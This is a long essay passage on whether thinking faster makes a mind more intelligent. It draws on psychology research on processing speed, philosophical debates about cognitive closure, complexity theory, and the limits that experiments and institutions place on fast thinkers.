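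Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence. Kievit, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence*, review several and find that people whose speed declines most also tend to lose the most fluid intelligence, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.78. Most of the few studies that tested which changed first found that speed changed before reasoning. If slowing generally comes first, it is unlikely to be just a result of worse reasoning, though an underlying disease could still affect speed before anything else.

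Speed and reasoning improve together in childhood. *Processing Speed, Working Memory, and Fluid Intelligence* reports that in 214 people aged 7 to 19, changes in speed accounted for nearly three-quarters of the growth in working memory, and that speed and working memory together accounted for almost half the growth in fluid intelligence. This fits the simultaneity mechanism, in which a faster thinker can keep more information available at once.

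In *Binet's Error*, Anderson (2017) argues that speed explains why people of the same age differ in intelligence but has nothing to do with why children become more capable as they grow up. He thinks Alfred Binet, the inventor of intelligence tests, was wrong to assume that one scale could measure both. An eight-year-old who scores like an average ten-year-old has a mental age of ten and, by the original formula, an IQ of 10/8 × 100, or 125. Binet's method treats the two children as equals, but in Anderson's theory they reach the same score in different ways. The younger child processes information faster, while the older one has better executive functions, such as the ability to suppress an impulse, switch between tasks and keep track of changing information.

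Anderson supposes that mental speed limits how complex a procedure a person can carry out, and that this speed stays constant through childhood. He accepts that older children react faster, but thinks this is because they have become better at selecting responses. When he and his colleagues compared children aged seven and eleven, the older ones were faster only on the version of a task that made it hard to select the right response. In another of his studies, children's inspection times were more closely related to IQ than to mental age, while the reverse was true of their reaction times.

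Anderson's theory also predicts that talents for words and for shapes will differ more in fast minds, because slowness limits both talents in slow minds. Among 181 children aged 8 to 12, scores on different tests did differ more in those with higher IQs. This result gives the theory some support, but a theory without a constant mental speed could predict it too. Anderson concedes that no task measures only speed or only executive functions, so no study has yet been able to rule out either his explanation or those of his rivals.

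If Anderson is right, children spend years learning to solve harder problems without their minds getting any faster. Speed might then explain most of the differences in intelligence between adults and still be only one way a mind can become more capable.

### Making people faster

The most direct test is to speed people up and see whether they become more intelligent. Practice is not a good way to do this. Anderson notes that experience shortens inspection times, but practice may make people faster only at judging lines.

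Speeding people up with a drug avoids this problem. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers nicotine through the skin to speed up their information processing, and tested whether their intelligence scores improved. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was getting nicotine and who was getting a placebo. Schubert was unlikely to be trying to discredit the theory, since in *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* she had listed a manuscript titled "General intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing".

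In their conference abstract *Faster equals smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues report testing 47 people, each with both nicotine and a placebo. The volunteers memorised a few items, then decided whether another item was among them. They reacted faster with nicotine, and an electrical peak in the brain that follows a stimulus by about a third of a second or more also came sooner. The drug accounted for an estimated 8 percent of the variation in reaction times and 12 percent in the peak's timing. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on intelligence scores and concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

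This conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect on intelligence scores was 5 percent, not much smaller than the effect on reaction times. If nicotine had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 5 percent. The theory also predicts only a small gain from a small increase in speed. If the drug made people faster by a third of the typical difference between individuals, and a 0.4 correlation between speed and intelligence were entirely causal, their IQs would rise by about two points, which is easy to miss in a study of 47 people. The experiment is therefore evidence mainly against the idea that a modest increase in speed produces a large increase in intelligence.

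Schubert and colleagues suggest that some structural property of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent. Speed would then be a sign of a good brain but not the cause of its good reasoning. Kievit and colleagues propose instead that the condition of the brain's white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect its regions, affects speed, which in turn affects fluid intelligence. In data from 555 people aged 18 to 87, this model fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It worked best with several partly independent kinds of speed, each contributing separately to fluid intelligence, so even this comparatively favourable evidence does not suggest that the whole mind runs at a single speed. Because they measured each person at only one age, they could not observe whether changes in white matter or speed came before changes in reasoning.

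## The view that some understanding is out of reach at any speed

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

Vinge used the dog to explain why he thought a superhuman mind would need more than speed. He called a mind like a person's but much faster "weakly superhuman". Such a mind could still be dangerous. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and he had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out within a few years of their own time. Three years for the prisoners would be about a minute and a half for the masters. A strongly superhuman mind would have some advantage besides greater speed. Vinge found it hard to say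 what that advantage would be, but he thought the difference would be profound and that many speculations about superintelligence had overlooked it.

Vinge also doubted that a fast mind could keep making good use of its time. He wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A copy of a person running 1,000 times faster than the original would reach that point in a few years. Vinge offered no evidence for this prediction, and no human has lived long enough to test it.

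The thought experiment doesn't prove that the fast dog would never have a human insight, though most people would probably say it never would. The world's hundreds of millions of dogs together live about a thousand years every minute without any sign of human insight, but each dog starts afresh, and a single dog with a thousand years of memories might do better. Deutsch could even agree that the fast dog would get nowhere, because he thinks dogs cannot explain anything. The thought experiment shows at most that speed is not enough for every mind, and leaves open whether it is enough for a human one.

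Vinge also mentions natural selection, which has no mind but produced wings, eyes and human brains over billions of years. He says that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. This makes the human advantage sound like one of speed, but natural selection also lacks any understanding of what it produces.

### Missing abilities

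Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence 5* that minds differ in quality. He compares humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it were no better or faster at the work they can do.

Comparing people is more useful here, because someone who lacks one ability may still have language, schooling and tools. A woman with face blindness may be as clever as anyone and still fail to recognise her sister in the street. Thinking about the face for longer does not make it look familiar. If some people lack an ability that most people have, there may also be abilities that all humans lack.

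But face blindness also shows how well a person can work around a missing ability. The woman can learn her sister's walk and hairline, and with photographs and a ruler she could match faces by measuring them. She would reason slowly to an answer that other people get at a glance. The reading group's notes on Bostrom list a similar advantage for digital minds, which could have specialised software, as powerful as human vision, for subjects where people have to rely on slow general reasoning. A mind with such software for chemistry might see at a glance how two molecules will react. Its thinking would differ in quality from a patient chemist's, but the chemist might still get the same answer.

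Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. In an online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they treat the quality of thinking as an advantage on top of speed. They point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if reproducing one neural signal took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They add that this leaves out any improvement in the quality of its thinking.

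Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain in the supplement what that improvement would be. Their historical example, the Spanish conquistadors, instead shows how much knowledge and tools can matter between equally capable minds, as Deutsch would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that small advantages in science, technology and planning have often let one group dominate another without any significant difference between their brains.

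### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn makes a stronger claim than Bostrom's in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. He says that something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to a human. He calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some kinds of mind could and others could not. Elementary arithmetic is relatively closed, because humans can do it and armadillos cannot.

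Unlike Deutsch, McGinn sees nothing supernatural in such limits. Ultraviolet light is as real and natural as visible light, although human eyes cannot detect it, and he sees no reason why human concepts should cover everything real.

McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why people are conscious, and argues that people cannot form a concept of it. Through introspection they learn about their experiences, but not how these depend on the brain. When they examine a brain, they see things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial arrangement could make consciousness intelligible. Scientists often posit things they cannot see, but he thinks they introduce only the concepts they need to explain their observations. They can explain everything they observe in a brain without mentioning consciousness, so he concludes that they will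 never arrive at the property that explains it.

If McGinn is right, speed does not help. In a footnote he says that even a large increase in general intelligence would not be enough. Our descendants could not solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes became, if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A faster copy of a person would form her concepts the same way the original does, so she could not solve it either.

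The philosopher Jerry Fodor reviewed McGinn's book on consciousness for the London Review of Books in 1991. He summed up McGinn's claim as saying that people are either not smart enough to solve the problem or "smart in the wrong way", and suggested that these may be the same thing. The distinction matters to whether speed can help, because a person who is not smart enough might need only more time or memory, while a person who is smart in the wrong way needs new ways of forming concepts.

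The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) gives the example of heredity, which was an unsolved problem before the discovery of DNA's structure but never a mystery in Chomsky's sense.

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that anyone who accepts that humans are part of the organic world should regard it as a truism that human understanding has limits. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to follow the same pattern. Rats lack the concept of a prime number, so no amount of training teaches them to run a maze based on primes. He adds that a mystery for one species may be easy for another. Ants and bees navigate by instinct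 in ways that people can match only with sophisticated instruments, if at all.

Vlerick quotes a more general argument from Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A brick has no beliefs and learns nothing, because it lacks the necessary internal structure. Anything that has beliefs must have some internal structure, and Fodor found it hard to see how that structure could fail to restrict the beliefs it can have.

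Vlerick accepts that human thought is restricted, but denies that this must put any part of the world out of reach. He imagines two creatures that represent points in space differently. One uses coordinates, and the other divides space into smaller and smaller frames. Each may be unable to use the other's method, but both can identify any point as precisely as they like. Similarly, people may be able to think about everything even if they can't think every possible thought.

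His example shows that restrictions need not lead to closure, but the two methods are not equally good for every purpose. One short equation describes a circle in coordinates. The other creature would have to list smaller and smaller frames endlessly, unless it found a rule that generated the list. A mind may therefore be able to represent every part of a pattern and still be very unlikely to notice the pattern.

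### From animals to humans

Dogs, rats and monkeys cannot ask questions in language or record the answers in writing. Their failure to understand prime numbers or electrons may show only that there is one threshold for understanding, which humans have passed, and it does not show that there are many more above it.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, another review of McGinn's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) points out that monkeys don't understand questions about electrons any more than they understand the answers, and writes that the monkey "isn't baffled". But people do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett accepts that some things may forever defy human understanding, but says that to make a convincing case, McGinn needs an actual creature that definitely understands a question and definitely cannot understand the answer.

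McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of perceptions, as the philosopher David Hume thought ideas were. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might still notice that the physical world needed explaining, and remain puzzled forever. The example shows that a mind with this kind of limit is conceivable, but not that any real mind has one.

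He also compares people who think about consciousness with five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. A child can wonder what would happen if she ran as fast as light, but she could not follow the answer. Dennett could reply that she will be able to when she grows up. But suppose her mind ran 1,000 times faster and never matured. If she still failed to understand relativity after centuries of lessons, she would be the creature Dennett asks for, with language and writing. If Anderson's theory is right that children become more capable without thinking faster, she might well fail. Nobody can say for certain, because real children's brains mature while they learn.

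People who believe in a ladder of minds can reply that there may be more than one threshold. Rats and monkeys both lack language, so if monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, at least one step came before language. Humans have passed a further threshold, but it may not be the last. Deutsch thinks it is the last, but he has other reasons for this, and the comparison with animals doesn't support either side.

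If there is another threshold, people are probably in the monkey's position, with no idea what questions lie beyond it. In a 2019 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that there may be questions people cannot yet frame, and that some may remain unknown forever. But he objects that nothing can be said about them, and that it is arrogant to assume they exist and will stay unknown. Dennett's point about the monkey is therefore a problem for McGinn, who thinks people can ask a question whose answer they cannot understand, but not for the idea that there are questions people will never think to ask. Still, it is hard to see what evidence there could be for any particular question of that kind.

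Boudry also imagines alien anthropologists who visited Earth about 40,000 years ago. They found people with no writing, mathematics or scientific instruments, and reported that most of the cosmos, including the curvature of space and time, was beyond human understanding. They were wrong, although human biology is no different now. This is a good reason not to judge what a species can understand by what it understands now. It is weaker evidence that humans can understand everything, because Boudry could only choose examples from ideas that people have come to understand.

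### What tools can do

Dennett mainly objects that McGinn considers only what Dennett calls naked brains. He says the brains people are born with probably cannot grasp long division without pencil and paper, let alone calculus. Vlerick makes the same point with McGinn's own example of flight. People can fly in aeroplanes even though they cannot fly by flapping their arms.

McGinn could answer that tools provide more processing power, whereas solving the problem of consciousness requires a different kind of thought. Vlerick replies that tools also change how people think. Immanuel Kant held that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein, with the help of mathematics, conceived of them differently. Vlerick concludes that nobody can prove closure without showing that no possible tool would overcome it.

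It would be just as hard to show that a suitable tool always exists. Even if one does, someone has to invent it and understand how to use it. A dog can fly in an aeroplane, but it could not have built one or worked out where it was going. Tools have let people do far more than they could with their brains alone, but this does not show that people can invent every tool they would need.

Dennett also argues against Chomsky and Fodor using their own work on language. Both have praised the human ability to understand an infinite number of sentences, so Dennett asks why people can't understand the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. But a person can follow the grammar of a sentence without understanding what it is about. Most readers can see that "every rational elliptic curve is modular" is a claim about all curves of a certain kind, but only people who have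 learned the concepts know what it means. Dennett would need to show that people can learn every such concept, which McGinn denies.

### Quantum mechanics without a picture

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People have representational understanding of something if they have a coherent theory that describes it correctly, and psychological understanding of a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. They can have either kind without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, is easy to grasp but false, while a true theory may never make intuitive sense to anyone.

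Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. When physicists fire electrons at a barrier with two slits, they assign a number called an amplitude to each route an electron could take to a given spot on a screen. The square of a route's amplitude is the chance that an electron will reach the spot when only that slit is open. If the two amplitudes are 0.1 and −0.1, one electron in a hundred reaches the spot with either slit open by itself. With both open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring and get zero, so opening the second slit should stop electrons from reaching the spot at all.

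Experiments confirm this kind of prediction, but it is very hard to picture what the electron is doing. Richard Feynman, a leading expert on the theory, said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Vlerick and Boudry say that people can use the equations to describe particles accurately even if they can never grasp superposition intuitively. If the theory is broadly correct, people are not closed to what it describes. Similarly, scientists might find a correct theory of consciousness even if it makes no intuitive sense.

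Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments concern only psychological understanding. This is a little unfair to his 1989 paper, where he also argues that scientists could never form the concept they need. But McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without either might find the problem of consciousness easy. People already form some concepts this way and used them to develop quantum mechanics, and he doesn't show that they could not do the same for consciousness.

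Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that pushed on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, which Newton himself called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, scientists never found a way to make gravity intelligible by that standard, and they gradually lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it.

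Chomsky and his critics could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether physicists understand gravity. Having a theory matters more to the work a mind can do than being able to picture how the world works, since engineers can send a spacecraft to Mars without being able to imagine how gravity crosses empty space. But Vlerick and Boudry go too far when they say that psychological closure makes no meaningful difference to the prospects of science. Scientists rely on their intuitions to decide which ideas are worth trying, so a mind that found superposition obvious might have discovered quantum mechanics much sooner and seen further consequences that people have missed.

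A correct theory might also be much harder to use than quantum mechanics. Boudry mentions the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything with 42, which nobody understands. Physicists, by contrast, can apply quantum mechanics to new cases, find mistakes in each other's calculations and design devices that depend on it. If people could only copy out a greater mind's theory, like the woman with the pencil, they would have little representational understanding of what it describes.

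### How anyone could tell

Failing to solve a problem for a long time is weak evidence of cognitive closure. In his review of McGinn, Fodor wrote that pessimists infer from past failure that people will never explain consciousness, while optimists point out that problems which once seemed hopeless have changed completely when somebody had a good idea. Boudry adds that science may slow down gradually instead of stopping abruptly. People who were stuck might not be able to tell whether their progress had slowed or stopped.

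*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* considers another approach, in which people study their own minds to find the limits of what they can understand, and then set aside any problems beyond those limits. But to show that a particular theory is beyond them, they would have to know something about what it contains and why human concepts cannot express it. The more they knew about this, the less the theory would seem to be beyond them. If they knew nothing about it, they could not tell a problem they could never solve from one that nobody had solved yet. Even if someone showed them the correct theory, they might mistake it for nonsense.

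Another mind could provide better evidence. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who can pick out red objects by asking his wife which ones are red. He cannot see the difference, but he has good reason to think there is one if she and other people independently sort the objects the same way.

A greater mind could give people similar evidence about ideas. Suppose it claimed to have a theory of consciousness, and the theory's surprising predictions kept coming true. If it could teach the theory to other minds of its kind but never to people, however patiently it taught them and whatever tools they used, this would be good evidence that people lacked something those minds had. To test whether people were merely too slow, the greater mind could also teach a person who thought 1,000 times faster than normal. If she still failed after a thousand years of lessons, slowness alone would seem a much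 less likely explanation, though she might conceivably have succeeded after ten thousand.

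## The view that the difference is one of cost

If the fast pupil might have understood the theory after ten thousand years of lessons, the time a mind needs matters as much as whether it could ever succeed. On this view, a slower or cruder reasoner could in principle do a greater mind's work, but the work may take longer than any lifetime. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes this point against people who rely on universality. He accepts that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", but objects that nobody can ignore it.

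Complexity theory studies how the time, memory and other resources a problem requires grow with its size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) says the gaps in these requirements are usually so vast that they amount to differences in kind. His example is the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

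### How steeply the work grows

Suppose a machine has n switches and works only when each is in the right position, on or off. Someone who has no clue which combination is right may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations, so every extra switch doubles the work. At a billion combinations a second, she could try every combination of 54 switches in a year. If she worked a million times faster, she could do the same for only 74 switches. Trying every combination of 100 switches would take her about 40 trillion years at the lower speed and 40 million years at the higher one.

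For other tasks, the number of steps grows much more slowly with size. If a task of size n takes n³ steps, a reasoner that takes a billion steps a second can finish a task of size about 316,000 in a year. A millionfold speed-up raises that to 31.6 million, which is 100 times larger. So the same speed-up can greatly extend what a reasoner can do or barely affect it, depending on the task.

Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Aaronson admits that the rule has odd consequences, such as counting a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient, but he says such methods rarely turn up.

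The logician Kurt Gödel applied this kind of reasoning to mathematics in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A machine can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string of up to n symbols. But even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and Aaronson says the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer had checked them.

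Gödel realised that there might be a much faster way to find proofs. Checking a proof is easy, and nobody has proved that finding one has to be much harder. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether people can always find a solution efficiently if they can check it efficiently. Almost all experts believe the answer is no.

### What a better method buys

A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare. Trying them all would take nearly two years at a billion routes a second. Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a better method in 1962. If two partial routes visit the same cities and end in the same place, only the shorter one can be part of the best trip. The traveller therefore starts with small groups of cities, records the shortest path through each group to each possible last city, and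 uses these records to find the shortest paths through larger groups. This takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps, or less than half a second at the same speed.

| Cities | Routes to try | Steps in the Held–Karp method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10¹² |

With ten cities, the Held–Karp method has hardly any advantage over trying every route. With 20, a traveller who tried every route could nearly make up for her worse method by working a million times faster, since she would finish in about a minute. With 30, she would need about 140 million years even at that speed, while a traveller using Held–Karp at the original speed would need 16 minutes. Someone who saw the two travellers solve only small problems might think that one was just a little quicker.

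The Held–Karp method uses much more memory than trying every route, which requires storing only the current route and the best so far. The Held–Karp table can have about 21 million entries for 20 cities and 32 billion for 30. The method's running time also still grows exponentially with the number of cities, and 50 cities would take about 89 years.

Aaronson gives an example in which the better method takes a single thought. A person can see by counting that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. The standard programs of 2011, given the same puzzle in formal logic, tried one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of such programs need exponentially many steps for puzzles of this kind, so a faster chip would let them handle only a few more pigeons.

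### Worst cases and exact answers

One objection is that complexity theory is about the hardest cases and perfect answers, which people rarely need. The traveller's problem partly supports this objection. If going directly from one city to another is never longer than making a detour, the Christofides algorithm efficiently finds a trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. Other methods usually do much better, and experts have found the shortest trips for some maps with tens of thousands of cities. The table shows how much computation two particular methods need, and many real maps can be solved with much less.

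Aaronson replies that researchers now study typical cases as well as the worst ones. Modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard even in randomly chosen cases, and for at least one of these, the discrete logarithm problem, random cases are known to be as hard as the hardest. Approximate answers may also be good enough for planning a trip but are useless for finding a cryptographic key, which must be exactly right.

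Complexity theory also describes how work grows as a problem gets larger, which need not show how many steps a problem of one particular size takes. Finding perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, so the theory's usual distinction doesn't apply. But Aaronson puts that number at roughly 10⁶⁰, which would take about 3 × 10⁴³ years at a billion steps a second.

Some of the longest solution times are only conjectured to be necessary, because nobody has proved that the travelling salesman problem has no efficient method. But mathematicians have proved that there is no efficient method of perfect play for chess generalized to boards of any size, with no limit on the number of moves.

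Every mind would need this much computation, however, so the requirement cannot explain how one mind could do what another cannot. Aaronson stresses that the problems theorists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers, and a superintelligence might find them intractable too. The amount of computation differs between minds when one notices structure in a problem that the other misses, as with the pigeons. Aaronson asks how mathematicians have made so much progress if finding proofs is intractable in general, and suggests that they may favour problems whose special structure makes them easier. If he is right, noticing structure matters a great deal in the problems people care about.

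### Finding the method

A slower reasoner can look for a better method instead of sticking to a crude one. A traveller who faces two years of comparing routes could spend the first month looking for a faster way, and if she discovered the Held–Karp method, she would have lost only that month. A slower reasoner can therefore do a greater mind's work in the time the crude method takes or the time needed to find a better one, whichever is shorter.

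Finding a method can also take a long time. A method that takes 100 bits to write down is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years, as with the 100 switches. Aaronson reports that the mathematician Gil Kalai made a similar suggestion about programs that could pass for a person in conversation. An efficient one might exist, but finding it might take exponential resources, so people might never be able to write it.

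The search takes far fewer steps if partial successes can guide it. Aaronson compares natural selection with a tornado that assembles an aeroplane from the parts in a junkyard. The expected number of tornadoes grows exponentially with the number of parts, because each tornado starts again from nothing. Natural selection keeps what works and builds on it, and simulations of evolution often find good solutions in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Someone adding up the numbers from 1 to a billion could likewise try the numbers from 1 to 10 first and notice the pairs. For other insights, there may be no partial successes to guide the search. Complexity theorists cannot yet tell which kind a given insight is, and Aaronson says the field is nowhere near being able to calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time for the human brain to evolve.

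The computing resources a mind needs may also bear on what understanding is. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a suitable reply at each point. A machine that only looked up replies could talk like a person, but the table would be far too large for the observable universe. Some critics of Searle's Chinese room argue that a program small enough to exist would need abstract concepts and an ability to reason, and would therefore understand what the table does not. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. If the argument is right, a mind without concepts could give the same good answers only with an impossible amount of resources.

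### Why time cannot replace memory

The Held–Karp method takes less time than trying every route but needs more memory. Extra time can make up for a lack of memory only up to a point. If a machine with s bits of memory follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, its current state determines its next one. It has only 2ˢ possible states, so after 2ˢ steps it must have stopped or returned to an earlier state, and if it has returned to one, it repeats the same steps forever. A machine with ten bits has 1,024 states, so it can never count to 2,000, however fast it runs.

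Nothing the size of a brain would reach this limit. Even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and for 100 gigabytes, Deutsch's estimate, the number of states has about 240 billion digits. If a fast mind did turn into Vinge's tape loop after a few thousand years, running out of states would not be the cause.

A machine with a small memory usually fails much sooner, because it loses information it needs later. Suppose a machine receives a list of 100 zeros and ones, then a second list, and has to determine whether the two are the same. If it has only 99 bits of memory, there are twice as many possible lists as states, so at least two different lists must leave it in the same state. It then cannot distinguish between those two lists, however long it runs.

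If both lists are on paper, the machine can compare the first digits, then the second, and so on. It needs to store only its place and the digit it is comparing, which takes about eight bits. The paper serves as part of its memory, so the machine and paper together have far more states than the machine alone. This works because the comparison can be split into steps that each need little memory.

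Outside storage can take forms other than writing. Aaronson mentions a technique by Andrew Drucker that helps people multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads by using a collection of stock photographs and their ability to recognise pictures they have seen before. The example makes it hard to say what an unaided mind can do, since the person writes nothing down but could not do the multiplication without the pictures.

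Aaronson explains that time and memory differ because a machine can reuse memory but not time. In T steps, it can fill at most about T places in its memory, but it can keep using the same s bits for as many as 2ˢ steps.

### Deadlines, rivals and lifetimes

Speed decides the outcome when an answer is useful only for a limited time. Suppose a code has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, and its users change the key every day. A machine that tries a billion keys a second needs up to 834 days to find one, so it will almost never find a key on the day it is used. A machine 1,000 times faster needs at most about 20 hours, so it can find the key every day. But if the users make the key ten bits longer, the faster machine needs up to 854 days, about as long as the slower one needed for the shorter key.

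Even a small advantage in speed can be enough to beat a rival. If two equally able mathematicians search for the same proof in the same way, the one who thinks 1 percent faster will always find it first.

A limited lifetime can make a difference in speed look like cognitive closure. Suppose a scientist works for 40 years and needs 30 to learn what her predecessors discovered. She has ten years left to add to it, which leaves her successors with more to learn. Once the subject takes 40 years to learn, nobody has time to advance it, even if each generation is as able as the last. The scientist's fast copy could learn it all in about two weeks and then start adding to it.

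Real scientists put this off by specialising and by writing better textbooks. Both remedies depend on somebody finding a way to divide or simplify the subject, and an idea that requires one person to know all of it would still be out of reach.

### Steps that must follow one another

A thousand people can sometimes replace one person who thinks 1,000 times faster. For example, they can divide the traveller's routes among themselves and compare them all in a thousandth of the time one of them would need. But some work cannot be divided this way, because each step needs the result of the one before.

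Suppose someone has to square a number, divide the result by a fixed large number, keep the remainder, and repeat the process on the remainder, for a billion rounds in all. At one second per round, she would need about 32 years, and her fast copy would need about 12 days. Extra workers could help with the arithmetic within a round, but they could not start the next round until that one was finished. Knowing the prime factors of the fixed number would allow a shortcut, saving time that extra workers could not.

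Most work includes some steps that must be done in order and others that can be shared out. If a tenth of a 100-day job must be done in order and the rest can be shared out perfectly, a thousand workers would finish in just over ten days, and a million would still need ten. A single worker who was 1,000 times faster would finish in under two and a half hours. She could also do a thousand people's shares one after another, provided she had enough memory to keep track of them. One fast worker is therefore a more reliable substitute for many slow ones than the reverse.

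*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a much faster mind would probably be qualitatively more intelligent because it could take so many more steps in the same time. Neurons are so slow that the brain must do anything it does within a second in about 100 successive steps, with many neurons working at once. A computer can perform billions of steps in that time, and most common computer programs could not work in only 100.

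The limit matters more for recognising a face or catching a ball than for doing mathematics, because a mathematician can string together millions of steps in a day and write down results as she goes. The argument shows that a fast mind could do at a glance some things that people can only work out slowly, and perhaps use them as single steps in longer thoughts.

### The pace of the outside world

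Thinking faster does not make anything else happen faster. In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom imagines a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a person's and watches a friend drop a teacup. To that mind, a fall from table height would seem to last about an hour, long enough to order a new cup. But it could save the falling cup only if it had an arm that moved fast enough.

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kelly criticised the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He wrote that no one could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take months or years, and a faster thinker cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. He added that physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without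 a collider. In his 2017 article, Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, so somebody still has to check it against the real thing.

Kelly goes too far in saying the physicists would learn nothing, since they might find something in old data that everyone else had missed. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Apparently they lacked the idea. The reply also says scientists can get results sooner by making experiments faster or smaller, running many at once, and choosing them better. It describes a machine that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at the same time.

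Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the time needed to get an answer. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, and a test takes a day but can detect contamination in a mixture of samples. Someone who tests one sample each day may need 999 days. If she tests a mixture of half the samples, and keeps halving the group that contains the bad one, she needs ten. She can even finish in one day by numbering the samples in binary and running ten tests at once, one for each binary digit. Each test mixes all the samples with a 1 in that position, so the ten results give the contaminated sample's number in binary. Thinking faster during the 999 days would not help unless she used the time to invent a better plan, and even the best plan would take a day because she has to wait for a test result.

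A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson describes, gives an idea of how many examples a learner needs when she can't choose her experiments. She has a list of H possible rules, one of which is correct, and sees randomly chosen examples. She wants a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of future cases, and accepts a probability δ of ending up with a worse one. Any rule on the list that fits (1/ε) × ln(H/δ) examples is enough, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a billion possible rules, and ε and δ both at 1 percent, she needs about 2,500 examples. If better judgement let her rule out all but a thousand rules in advance, she would still need about 1,150. A faster mind could search the list sooner, but it would need as many examples.

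Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and his critics. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from a little more of it. He compares intelligence to pilots, since an air force without spare planes gains little from hiring more of them. He finds it implausible that social obstacles or the need for data would make better-than-human intelligence nearly useless. But he notes that experiments often have to build on one another, so a project such as curing cancer may take some minimum time regardless of how much intelligence is available.

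If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results, an infinitely fast thinker still needs two years. Institutions can set a minimum too. If a committee has to approve each trial and meets once a month, ten trials in a row take at least nine months, even if each gives its result overnight.

In *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This is a fair objection, because the person who tests one sample a day might also think that a wait of nearly three years is unavoidable. But some questions are about what happens over a long time. A fast thinker who wants to know whether a drug is safe after ten years of use might find an early sign that predicts it. To confirm that the sign is reliable,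 though, she needs people who have taken the drug, or a very similar one, for ten years.

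## Whether people solve harder problems when given unlimited time

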